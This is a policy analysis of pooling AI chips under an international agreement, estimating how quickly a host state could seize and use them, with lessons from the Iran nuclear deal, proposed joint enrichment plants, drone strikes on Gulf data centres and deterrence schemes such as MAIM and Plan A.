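The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the main precedent with numerical estimates of breakout time. Iran enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, which it connects in groups called cascades. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* puts Iran's breakout time at about two to three months before an interim agreement in 2013. Arms Control Association's *Appendix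 D* says the 2015 deal would extend breakout time to at least 12 months for more than a decade.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. The deal let it keep 6,104 of them in place and use 5,060 of those to enrich uranium. Iranian workers moved most of the rest into storage at the Natanz enrichment plant, under IAEA seals and monitoring. Iran was allowed to take machines out only to replace failed ones. The seals could not stop Iran from opening the store, but inspectors would know if it did.

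Iran's longer breakout time depended on storing centrifuges and also on cutting its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms at a low level of enrichment. Before the interim agreement, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and reaching that level takes about 90 percent of the work needed for a bomb. A trained model's weights are similar because most of the work has already gone into them. Storing the chips but leaving a capable model within the host's reach would be like removing the centrifuges but leaving the 20 percent uranium.

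#### How fast Iran could put them back

Critics thought Iran could reinstall the centrifuges too quickly. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, wanted Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges, warning that reinstalling them would lead to breakout times "far less than a year" (quoted in The Tower). His institute's *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran* also advised against leaving idle centrifuges installed at an enrichment plant. The deal went further by having Iran remove most of them, but JINSA (2022), an American think tank critical of the deal, still considered storage inside Iran a significant concession.

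Much of the disagreement is about how quickly Iran could install centrifuges, which nobody outside Iran could measure in advance. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* estimates that a breakout would take four to five months if Iran could install about six cascades a month, using machines much better than the stored ones. At that rate, roughly 1,000 centrifuges a month, Iran would need about 13 months to reinstall all the stored machines. But each cascade could start enriching as soon as it was ready.

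A store of AI chips has the same weakness. If engineers needed 100 days to install 100,000 H100-equivalents but could put each batch to work immediately, they would finish a run the size of Grok 4's on day 108, rather than on day 158 if they waited until every chip was installed. Installation would delay the run by only 50 days, half the time needed to install the chips.

Later events did not settle the argument about Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) put breakout time at roughly four months by that September. Iran had also built up its uranium stock by then, so that estimate does not show how quickly it could have reinstalled stored machines.

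The delay would have shrunk even if everyone had kept to the deal. Based on Iran's plans for more advanced centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected breakout time to fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. In 2022, US officials thought that even a restored deal would give less than 12 months, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. Better algorithms would similarly shorten a chip store's breakout time, so its owner would have to keep adding delay or removing chips.

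### Separating parts before a crisis

The table gives rough judgements for a store of 100,000 H100-equivalents. No government has tested any of these delays on AI chips.

| Measure | Delay it might add | Cost to normal use | How the host could prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep network equipment in another country | One to three months, or longer under an export ban | None for a store, but a working site cannot do without it | Buy the same equipment for an ordinary data centre |
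| Use a building without heavy power or cooling | At least four months if the host has to build a data centre, but only weeks if it has one | None for a store, but a working site cannot do without them | Build a data centre nearby for its own use |
| Keep model weights abroad | Weeks or months if the host has to train a new model, none if it has a copy | Nobody can run that model at the site | Copy or download a model beforehand |
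| Limit spare parts | Little at first, then more each month | Longer stoppages while technicians wait for deliveries | Report working parts as broken and keep them |
| Rely on foreign technicians | One to three months | Higher wages and slower repairs | Train its own people at another data centre |

These delays overlap. A host can order switches, train technicians and build a power connection at the same time, so it waits only for whichever takes longest. For example, five measures that each add three months may add only three months in total.

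The host's other data centres matter more than anything inside the store. At the ratio of chips to power at Meta's Los Lunas site, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 88 megawatts. A country with that much spare capacity elsewhere could truck the chips there and have local technicians who already know the work install them. Inspectors should track how much powered and cooled space the host has free, as well as check the seals on the store.

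Owners could also divide the servers, keeping the chip modules in one country and the boards that hold them in another. A proposal published by the Arms Control Association applied a similar idea to Iran's future centrifuges. Iran could have made and stored components for a later generation but would not have needed to assemble them, apart from test machines, until at least 2019. A host might still buy or copy the missing boards. Refitting thousands of modules would also damage some of them, so the method suits only chips that owners do not expect to need soon.

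Limits on spares fail if the host can build a private stock. It might declare a working pump broken, receive a new one and keep both. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues bans the salvage or resale of components from discarded AI hardware without permission. A pooling agreement could extend this rule to pumps, switches and power equipment, and require technicians to hand over each failed part before they receive a new one.

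### Why separation suits stored chips better

Strict separation causes almost no disruption when nobody is using the chips, but a working data centre needs its power, cooling, network and software in the same place every day. If its owner moved the switches abroad, the site would stop working. The owner can limit how many spare parts are kept on site and who repairs the machines, but most of the equipment the host would need after a seizure has to stay in the building.

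Scher and Thiergart describe a milder form of separation that could be used while a site is running. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that users exchange with a model, but not the much larger flow of data between chips in a training run. They think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

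A single group of 128 chips would need about 90 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 124 years to match Grok 4's training run. A host that seized 100,000 chips would have to reconnect nearly 800 groups before using them all in one training run. It could shorten that work by buying the cables and switches beforehand. The host could still run an existing model, because the arrangement is meant to allow that use.

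Model weights create a conflict between inspection and protection against seizure. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre so that inspectors can monitor every copy. This makes secret misuse harder, but a host that seizes the data centre also gets the weights. Running the most capable models only in countries that already have them would help limit the damage.

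### Foreign-run centrifuges on Iranian soil

Thomson and Forden (2006), in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, combined several of these measures in a detailed proposal for Iran and Western governments to jointly own and run an enrichment plant in Iran. Sir John Thomson was a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden had worked for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. Under their plan, Iran would enrich uranium nowhere else, and Western technicians, accountants and managers would take part in all of the plant's operations.

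The two men describe the practical arrangements in The Forward's *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*. The partnership would lease about 50,000 advanced centrifuges from Urenco, the European enrichment company, and install them in batches over seven years or more. Opaque casings would hide their sensitive parts, and only people from Urenco's home countries would handle them. Most workers on each shift would be foreigners. The centrifuges would contain mechanisms to disable them if Iran tried to take over the plant.

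Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, reports that the Urenco machines were about 50 times as powerful as Iran's own. He saw their complexity as a safeguard because Iranian engineers would have found them harder to repair after the disabling mechanism worked. Forden and Thomson expected repairs to require a development programme of many years.

The same power would have been dangerous if the mechanism had failed. If only 1 percent of the 50,000 machines had survived, Iran would have had 500, equal to about 25,000 of its older centrifuges. That is more than it had installed before the 2015 deal. An owner that sends its fastest chips to a host because they are hard to repair takes the same risk.

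#### Objections to the plan

Thomson and Forden admitted that Iran could seize the plant but thought it unlikely. They argued that a government set on building a bomb would do better to refuse the plan than to seize the property of powerful states and reveal its intentions before it had a weapon. Thomson later replied to two main objections, that Iran would use the plant as cover for secret work and that it would take the plant over. He argued that international staff would make both harder and that Iran would struggle to copy the enclosed machines.

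This reasoning applies only to the government that signs the agreement, and the incentive to seize could change faster for AI than for uranium. A data centre that is hardly worth seizing when it opens may become well worth seizing after researchers find a better way to train models.

In 2025, American negotiators were considering another joint enrichment scheme. In The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson advised the United States to assume that Iran could seize any centrifuges on its soil, whoever ran them at first. They also warned that Iran could take foreign inspectors hostage.

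Arms Control Wonk (2014) also quotes a political objection, that Iran would win international support for enrichment after defying the UN Security Council and other countries might copy its defiance. The Soufan Center (2025) reports that Iranian officials feared the other members of a joint scheme could expel Iran and cut off its fuel. A host that had helped pay for an AI data centre would have similar doubts about foreign technicians who could disable it.

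Nobody built the plant that Thomson and Forden proposed, so their disabling arrangements have never been tested in a real seizure. Nephew and Clawson's assumption is safer for planning. An analyst should first calculate breakout time as if every safeguard inside the building had failed, and then decide how much extra delay to count on.

### Guards and barriers during a seizure

Once troops arrive, barriers and guards can buy time for staff to remove or disable a few essential parts. They succeed only if

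barrier delay > time to confirm the alarm + time to decide + time to act

Suppose strong doors and an inner fence hold soldiers back for an hour. If staff need 10 minutes to confirm what is happening, 20 minutes to get a decision and 20 minutes to act, they finish with 10 minutes to spare. They would run out of time if they also had to wait for a diplomatic reply.

The hour does not usefully extend breakout time, but it may give staff the chance to cause a delay of months. In normal use, the barriers slow repairs and make it harder for fire crews to get in. The host can prepare by studying the building plans, placing agents among the staff or faking a fire. It might also avoid a raid by taking over the company that employs the technicians.

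A military base already has fences and armed guards, but the guards belong to the host's army, which would carry out the seizure. Military secrecy would also make inspections harder. Barnett and Scher at MIRI ask how agreements could discourage governments from placing AI chips in sensitive military facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They acknowledge that some governments might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger the centres pose. A civilian site with strong inner barriers would be easier to inspect and would keep the host's soldiers further from the chips.

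#### The French nuclear test of April 1961

France may have detonated a nuclear device to keep it from mutinous generals. In April 1961, generals opposed to Algeria's independence from France seized Algiers. A device was awaiting a test at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. The test team detonated it on 25 April, as the revolt was collapsing.

According to one account, President Charles de Gaulle's government hurried the test so that the generals could not take the device. Others reply that scientists had already planned the test for about that time. The explosion was much weaker than the device's designers wanted, which might have been due to haste or an ordinary technical failure. Neither the date nor the weak explosion proves which account is right.

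If the government did hurry the test, the plan worked because the people at Reggane still obeyed Paris and had several days to act. Staff at a data centre might have an hour, and some of them might support the host. They also couldn't use up the chips the way a test uses up a bomb. They would have to disable essential parts or take them off the site, and the host would keep the rest of the equipment.

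### Who may give the order

The manager on site can act fastest but is also the easiest for the host to threaten. An international council is harder to threaten but probably too slow, especially if one member can block the decision. An automatic system doesn't have to wait for a decision, but it might mistake firefighters for soldiers. The parties could let the shift leader order a reversible step, such as stopping the chips and locking essential parts in a vault, and require approval from a duty officer abroad before anyone disabled equipment permanently. If the host cut communications and armed troops broke through the inner barrier, the shift leader could do so without that approval.

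False alarms are the main reason to begin with a reversible step. If each year carried a 1 percent chance of a seizure and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. By the Carnegie Endowment's revenue estimate, a three-month closure would cost a busy 100-megawatt site about $600 million, while a two-day closure to return parts from a vault would cost about $13 million. With one false alarm a decade, the average yearly loss would be $60 million for the long closure and $1.3 million for the short one.

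One weakness of reversible steps is that the host might open the vault within days. The parties could reduce this risk by flying the most important parts out of the country whenever tension rises, before the host can close its airspace. The owner would lose some working time, and the move could offend the host.

The host must accept the denial plan in advance. Otherwise its police could treat the technicians as saboteurs, and the host could call their action an attack that justified the seizure. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft include physically disabling facilities, but outside emergencies they are a last resort. A host-state agreement would therefore need to define which events count as an emergency at the site and give the staff immunity for following the plan.

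Legal immunity may not protect staff from angry soldiers. Guards should delay entry but not be expected to fight an army, and the plan should never require anyone to stay behind or do something that could injure people. Staff should be unable to reverse any step that permanently disables the site, and the host should know this beforehand so that it has less reason to threaten them. It might still detain them to discourage other states from attacking the site.

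### Waiting for replacement parts

After a successful denial, the host's delay depends on how soon it can replace the missing parts. The best parts to protect are few, easy to move and hard to make, and have no close substitute in ordinary data centres. Common cables are a poor choice because a host might replace them in days. Specialised network equipment could take months to obtain if suppliers refused to sell it. Large power transformers can take years to arrive once ordered, but they are too heavy for staff to remove, and a government could take one from elsewhere on its grid.

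Disabling only part of a site would delay the host much less than disabling all of it. Suppose the staff disabled the whole network of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the host needed 90 days to replace it. A training run the size of Grok 4's would finish on day 148. If half the chips kept working from the start and the rest returned on day 90, the run would finish on day 103, cutting the delay from 90 days to 45. For a host that only wanted to run existing models, half a site might be enough.

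Suppliers can lengthen the wait for parts by banning exports, which would do little harm to lawful sites if the ban covers only the host. The MIRI draft would also allow limits on the world's yearly production of AI chips, to leave fewer surplus chips for a government planning a breakout. Neither measure affects parts the host has already stockpiled, so estimates of the delay should use suppliers' delivery times only for parts it could not have bought in advance.

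## Weighing strikes by other states

If every safeguard at a seized data centre fails, other states can still try to destroy it. Pooling puts the chips in known places. As Scher and colleagues argue, this may deter a host from seizing chips it expects to lose.

The same exposure could lead a rival to attack an honest host. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the host will seize the chips next year, and a 50 percent chance that its own response to a seizure would come too late. Waiting then carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and a government that sees superintelligence as a threat to its survival might prefer to bomb first. If the rival expected to stop nine seizures out of ten, the risk of waiting would fall to 1 percent. Reliable ways to respond after a seizure therefore also protect hosts that keep their word.

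### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain by landing near it, and a second Bahraini site was damaged in April. EnterpriseAM, citing Amazon's service dashboard, reports structural damage, power cuts and fires.

In September, Amazon had still not restored its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. It was replacing the affected infrastructure in the UAE. In Bahrain, it had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved before the service went offline, and it promised another update in early 2027.

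Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" because they are sprawling, appear on Google Maps and are hard to protect against drones. The attacks support this claim, since even a near miss damaged one site. Before the war, Winter-Levy had opposed building American AI data centres in the Middle East.

Iran's strikes on commercial cloud sites are much weaker evidence that a strike could quickly stop a seized AI cluster. The sites were not hardened, and Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one. A cloud service can also stay offline for months while many of its servers still work. A host in the middle of a forbidden training run would probably do whatever it could to salvage the surviving chips and move them to another building.

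### Dispersal and hardening

After the attacks, the UAE began to reconsider its planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM, it may build a network of data centres across the country instead of one 26-square-kilometre campus. The plan is not final and would probably not affect Stargate UAE, which is already under construction.

Spreading the chips across many sites would make it harder for Iran to disrupt the whole project. If the chips belonged to a pool and the UAE seized them, spreading them out would also make the seizure harder to reverse. Suppose the UAE built 25 sites of 200 megawatts each. At the Los Lunas site's ratio of chips to power, each would hold about 227,000 H100-equivalents, which could do as much computation in less than four weeks as was used to train Grok 4. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying any one site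 would have only a 7 percent chance of destroying all 25.

The owner can also harden each site. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that the cheaper options are jammers that throw drones off course and nets that catch them. Building underground or installing missile defences like Israel's Iron Dome is expensive. G42 and the Saudi company Humain say they will harden their sites but have not given details. Winter-Levy warns that the cost makes Gulf data centres look less profitable.

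Another suggestion is to keep spare parts on hand so that a damaged site can recover quickly. This conflicts with limiting spares to slow down a host that seizes the site. One compromise is to keep the spares in a neighbouring country, so that the owner can send them after an attack but withhold them after a seizure.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the great powers from racing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. The argument has four premises:

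1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals will therefore act before such a project succeeds.
3. They are able to stop it, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. Their options range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. Each government knows this, so none makes an aggressive bid for dominance.

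Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) lend some support to the third premise, since they consider American frontier AI research vulnerable to sabotage.

The second premise is less secure. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a government has to attack before the harm occurs, based on its judgement of what a rival's AI will soon be able to do. It could act too early and start a needless conflict, or act so late that the threat was useless. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* quotes a critic who calls the scheme "fundamentally unstable", partly because it involves several competing actors. Each additional government adds another chance of misreading the evidence.

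A pooled facility would make the evidence clearer. Other states may disagree about how close a secret project is to superintelligence, but they can all see that a host has expelled the inspectors. The fourth premise could still fail if the host believed it could finish before anyone attacked.

### Compute destruction in Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. To keep the deal in force, countries deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, all chips would go to secure data centres that both sides can audit.

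Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by someone who commented on a draft of the plan, describes how the threat would work. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips there would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either power caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would be in special zones that the rival could also destroy.

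The destruction is meant to apply only to computing power added after the deal, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors. Forethought adds that countries would keep other chips in "cold storage", roughly in proportion to what they had before, and that these would not be threatened with destruction.

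These stores affect who would be willing to carry out the threat. By 2040, China would have 20 percent of the world's active computing power and the United States 35 percent. Of the chips in cold storage, China would have 8 percent and the United States 80 percent. If both sides lost their active chips, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore have to either tolerate an American violation or make its own position much worse.

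Forethought also argues against the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking first, but in Plan A it could stop a government from punishing a violation, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return. The threat to punish is believable only while both governments believe that a fast race to superintelligence would be worse than losing most of their computing power and much of their industry, and a new president might not believe this.

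Moving the chips next to a rival creates another risk. If American chips in Mongolia needed only a Chinese message to run, China could send troops across the border, seize the chips and use them. The chips would therefore need American approval as well.

### The timing condition

A strike can prevent a breakout only if

detection time + decision time + attack time < time the seizer needs

with both sides of the inequality starting at the seizure. Attack time lasts until the chips stop working, so it includes any repeat strikes.

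Suppose other states need one day to confirm the seizure, 14 to decide and five to carry out the attack, or 20 days in total. The table compares those 20 days with what a host could do with 100,000 H100-equivalents at a running site, if it needed a week to take control and restore service.

| What the host wants | Time it needs | Result of a 20-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Run an existing model that can do AI research | 7 days | 13 days too late |
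| Pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 days | 13 days too late |
| Match Grok 4's capability after two more years of better algorithms | 13 days | 7 days too late |
| Match Grok 4's training computation | 65 days | 45 days to spare |

A strike is therefore a plausible response to a long training run, but a poor one to a host that already has a capable model. Plan A would leave even less time to respond, because countries keep adding chips while the deal lasts. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It relies on the AI Futures Project's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research rapidly improves itself, goes about five times as fast with each tenfold increase in computing power. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than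 a day in 2040.

The decision to strike may well take longest. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 was obvious immediately, and the UN Security Council imposed trade sanctions four days later. It authorised navies to enforce them 23 days after the invasion, but the air campaign against Iraq did not begin until day 168. The coalition was preparing for a large ground war, so a single strike on a data centre could come much sooner. Still, a host that needed 65 days would have finished more than three months before the air campaign began.

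*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how each side could see and destroy the other's chips but contains no decision procedures. For a pooled facility, governments would need to agree beforehand who decides whether to strike, what evidence is enough and how long they have to decide.

#### What a late strike leaves behind

After a strike, the host can resume training on any surviving chips from a saved copy of the partly trained model. Developers regularly save such copies, and the host can keep them in another building.

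This table shows when a 58-day training run would finish, counting from the first day of training, if a strike destroyed part of the site. The calculation assumes that the host can use all the surviving chips together but cannot replace the destroyed ones.

| Day of the strike | Half the chips destroyed | 90 percent destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Day 106 | Day 490 |
| 30 | Day 86 | Day 310 |
| 50 | Day 66 | Day 130 |

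Destroying half the chips on day 50 would delay the host by only eight days. To gain much time, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them or strike early. In practice, damage to the network and cooling could add to these delays, while chips at other sites could shorten them.

Once the training run is finished, the host can send the model abroad before a strike. At 8-bit precision, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. Forethought expects a state that broke the deal to copy out its weights and research continuously. A strike would then limit how many copies of the model the host could run, but would not destroy the model.

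### Measures to try before force

Other states with weeks to spare can first try measures that are less likely to kill anyone. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, on what the United States should do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Stokes puts cyberattacks and infiltration ahead of bombs, because cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls physical attacks the most dangerous option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, adds that Stokes wants the United States to begin preparing drills.

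If the host state seized a facility, the owner would first stop renewing the chips' operating licences and recall its technicians. If the locks failed, several further steps would remain.

#### Sanctions

Governments can freeze the host's foreign assets and stop trading with it within days. But sanctions work by changing the host's mind, which may take longer than the training run. Iraq stayed in Kuwait through more than five months of sanctions. Sanctions are more useful as a threat before the seizure.

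#### Cutting off parts and power

Cutting off electricity works much faster than banning parts. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 88 megawatts, and if that power comes from a neighbouring country, the neighbour can cut it off at once. The host could turn to diesel generators, but they would burn about half a million litres of fuel a day, enough to fill roughly 15 road tankers.

A scheme's designers could plan for this by choosing a site that depends on imported electricity and limiting the generators and fuel it may keep. The line should serve only the data centre, so that cutting it does not black out hospitals. However, the neighbour supplying the electricity could also threaten to cut it off to blackmail an honest host. Two lines from countries in different alliances would reduce that danger, but both countries would have to agree to cut their lines after a seizure.

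#### Blockade

A blockade could stop fuel, spare parts and foreign engineers from reaching the host, but it would achieve little against a host with its own power stations and ample stored supplies. It is also much closer to war than sanctions are, because a ship or aircraft that tries to get through can start a battle. The UN Charter lists blockades among the military measures that the Security Council can take, and lists breaking off trade and communications among the non-military ones.

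Governments should prepare these measures together, because trying them one after another would use up the available time. If a strike takes five days and has to end by day 40, they must decide by day 35, and by then they should know whether the power cut worked. If the host needs only a week, they might have time for little more than the licence measures and the power cut.

### Errors, escalation and harm to the host

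Jeremie Harris, co-author of *America's Superintelligence Project*, says in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that today's verification technology could not confirm with confidence that China had stopped its AI development. Seizure of a facility is easier to detect, because inspectors know when they have been shut out, but they will not be able to tell what happens inside afterwards. Heat and electricity use may show that the chips are running, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Governments would have to choose between bombing on the evidence of the seizure alone and waiting for proof they may never get.

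Forethought suggests that as the stock of chips grows, states could respond faster by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the time humans take to decide, but also their last chance to notice a mistake. If the American and Chinese systems each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a decade would be 18 percent. The other side might then retaliate, so a single error could destroy both countries' data centres.

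The risk of escalation is the main objection to a strike when the host is a great power. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state, which might respond anywhere. The host might therefore doubt that a rival would carry out its threat, and a rival that did could start a war worse than the breakout it feared. A small host is less able to retaliate, but it may have a protector that can.

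The threat is also harder to organise when there are more than two powers. Forethought gives the example of a Europe that has caught up in AI, with some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's chips, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. But China might have joined Europe in breaking the deal.

A small host could suffer for another state's violation. If the United States broke its promises under Plan A, for example, the missiles would land in Mongolia. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. He expects host governments to bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees, and he doubts that making infrastructure vulnerable necessarily makes the situation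 stable.

A host might reasonably demand compensation fixed in advance, shelters for the workers and a warning before any attack. A few hours' warning would give a seizer time to copy the weights, but the seizer has probably done that already. It could also remove some chips in that time, but not 100,000. The attacker would therefore lose little by giving the warning, which could save everyone in the building.

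### Defences that also protect a seizer

An honest host has good reason to defend its site. In late March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, including American technology firms and G42. But the host's air defences would also protect the site if the host seized the chips. Deep underground halls would be even harder to overcome, because the host could not be made to give them up and an attacker could not easily check the damage.

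Great powers face the same conflict over clusters on their own territory. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* argues that American AI companies spend too little on security against hostile states, and proposes special zones for clusters of at least five gigawatts. If the United States later joined an agreement and broke it, the protection built for these clusters could make them harder for other states to disable.

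Forethought worries that a state planning to break the deal would send troops to defend its data centres. It suggests barring the United States from any military presence near its data centres abroad or near the country that hosts them, and applying the same rule to other owners. This rule addresses an owner that breaks the deal, but a host that seizes the chips already has its own army there.

The parties could instead choose defences by the kind of attacker they stop. Nets and jammers work against cheap drones but would not stop a large air force. A pooling agreement could allow nets and jammers, forbid underground halls, and put any missile defences under foreign crews who would leave if the host seized the site. The host would still be exposed to an unprovoked attack by a great power, so it would need a guarantee from that power's rivals, and few small states would find such terms attractive.

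#### Near cities or far from them

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building AI data centres far from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, which makes it less likely to lead to a wider war. Remote siting also makes the threat of a strike more believable, because a government may hesitate to bomb a building surrounded by homes. For the same reason, however, a frightened rival would find it easier to strike a remote site early.

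The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It deliberately leave this requirement out, on the grounds that other states could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby, and that many data centres already stand near cities. The first reason is convincing if the shutdown means cutting a power line, but less convincing if it means firing missiles, as the fires in the Gulf suggest. The second is a strong practical point, since nobody could build new remote sites before the draft's 120-day deadline.

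The two positions suit different sites. Existing data centres near cities can join the scheme where they are, with a separate power line that other states could cut without bombing anything. A new site for foreign chips should be outside any city but within a few hours of an international airport, so that inspectors can reach it quickly.

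## Judging whether consolidation lengthens or shortens breakout time

A strike, like any other response, works only if other states have enough time. Pooling chips can lengthen or shorten that time, depending on which state breaks out and what would have happened to the chips otherwise. A country that sends its chips abroad takes longer to break out, while the country that hosts them may break out much faster.

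### Choosing the baseline

Consolidation looks best when compared with leaving chips scattered and uninspected. If chips were left that way, a government could start a forbidden training run without expelling any inspectors, and its rivals might not notice until the run was over. Tracking only new chips would not solve this. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training run in 58 days, no matter how many chips were monitored elsewhere.

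Consolidation is harder to justify when compared with monitoring large data centres where they already are. Monitoring leaves the hardware with the same government, but to misuse it, that government must deceive the inspectors or expel them. This hardly changes its breakout time, but it gives other states a better chance of an early warning. Since they can get that warning without moving a large data centre, a plan to move one needs some further benefit, such as taking the chips away from a government that might misuse them.

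Inspectors may be unable to watch thousands of small clusters. Moving the chips to a domestic hub makes inspection practical, but it also saves a government that seizes them some of the time it would have spent gathering them. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents in 100 clusters of 1,000. Each cluster alone would need almost 16 years to match Grok 4's training run. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to consolidate, which is a rough guide to how long a determined government would need to gather the chips itself. A hub could therefore shorten that government's breakout by up to four months.

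Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version, in which countries would declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would reach the sites with the shortest breakout times first, but governments would have longer to hide smaller sites.

### Four states compared

The table shows how long four imaginary states would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. It assumes that each state can use all its chips together, that the chips have no locks, and that a government needs a week to take over an inspected site. Stored or newly delivered chips take three months to install.

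| State | Chips scattered, no inspection | Monitoring in place | Pooling abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power that keeps 1,000,000 chips at home | 6 days | 13 days | 13 days |
| Third state with 10,000 chips that hosts 100,000 more | 19 months | 19 months | 60 days |
| State that sends away all its 100,000 chips | 58 days | 65 days | 5 months, plus the time to obtain new chips |
| State outside the agreement with 10,000 chips | 19 months | 19 months | 19 months |

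The large changes are all in the last column, and only for the two states that send or receive chips. The size of each change depends on how many chips cross the border relative to how many the country had before. If the great power sent 100,000 of its million chips to the third state, its own training run would take only 15 hours longer. The third state would then have 110,000 chips, and its run would shrink from 19 months to 53 days, plus the week to take control. The great power would have to send away 900,000 chips before its own run took 58 days.

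A pause makes an outsider's programme more important because everyone else has stopped, although pooling does not directly change what the outsider can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think an American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would last until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

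Export controls can slow an outsider. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. AI chips typically last only a few years, so an embargo would stop an outsider's stock from growing and gradually shrink it. The draft would still let outsiders rent monitored chips inside member states, although members could ban this too.

### How long a state without chips would need

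A country that has sent its chips abroad may still have its empty data centres, with their power lines and cooling. It would then need only new chips and the time to install them. A country without a suitable building would have to build one as well.

The fastest completed build in Finke's figures took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12. The Carnegie Endowment's averages from approval to running chips are longer, at 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, but they are for commercial projects. A government preparing to break out could waive permits and give its own project priority for electricity. It is therefore safer for other states to plan around the four-month case.

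The time needed to obtain the chips is harder to estimate. Commercial delivery times are a poor guide for a country under an embargo, because it might have stockpiled chips in advance, or might have to smuggle them or build a chip industry. The next table compares a country that already has the chips with one that needs an assumed 12 months to get them.

| Building speed | Total if the chips are ready | Total if the chips take 12 months |
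|---|---|---|
| Fastest completed build, 4 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Fastest planned gigawatt site, 12 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| UAE average, 22 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| US average, 24 months | 26 months | 26 months |

The gigawatt site holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and the others hold 100,000. Construction and the search for chips happen at the same time, so the table includes only the longer of the two. It adds three months for installation when the chips arrive at a finished building, but not when the construction figure already includes that work.

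A non-host can be held back by how fast it can build or by how soon it can get chips, and improving one helps little if the other limits it more. Governments that want to slow a non-host need to know which one is the bottleneck.

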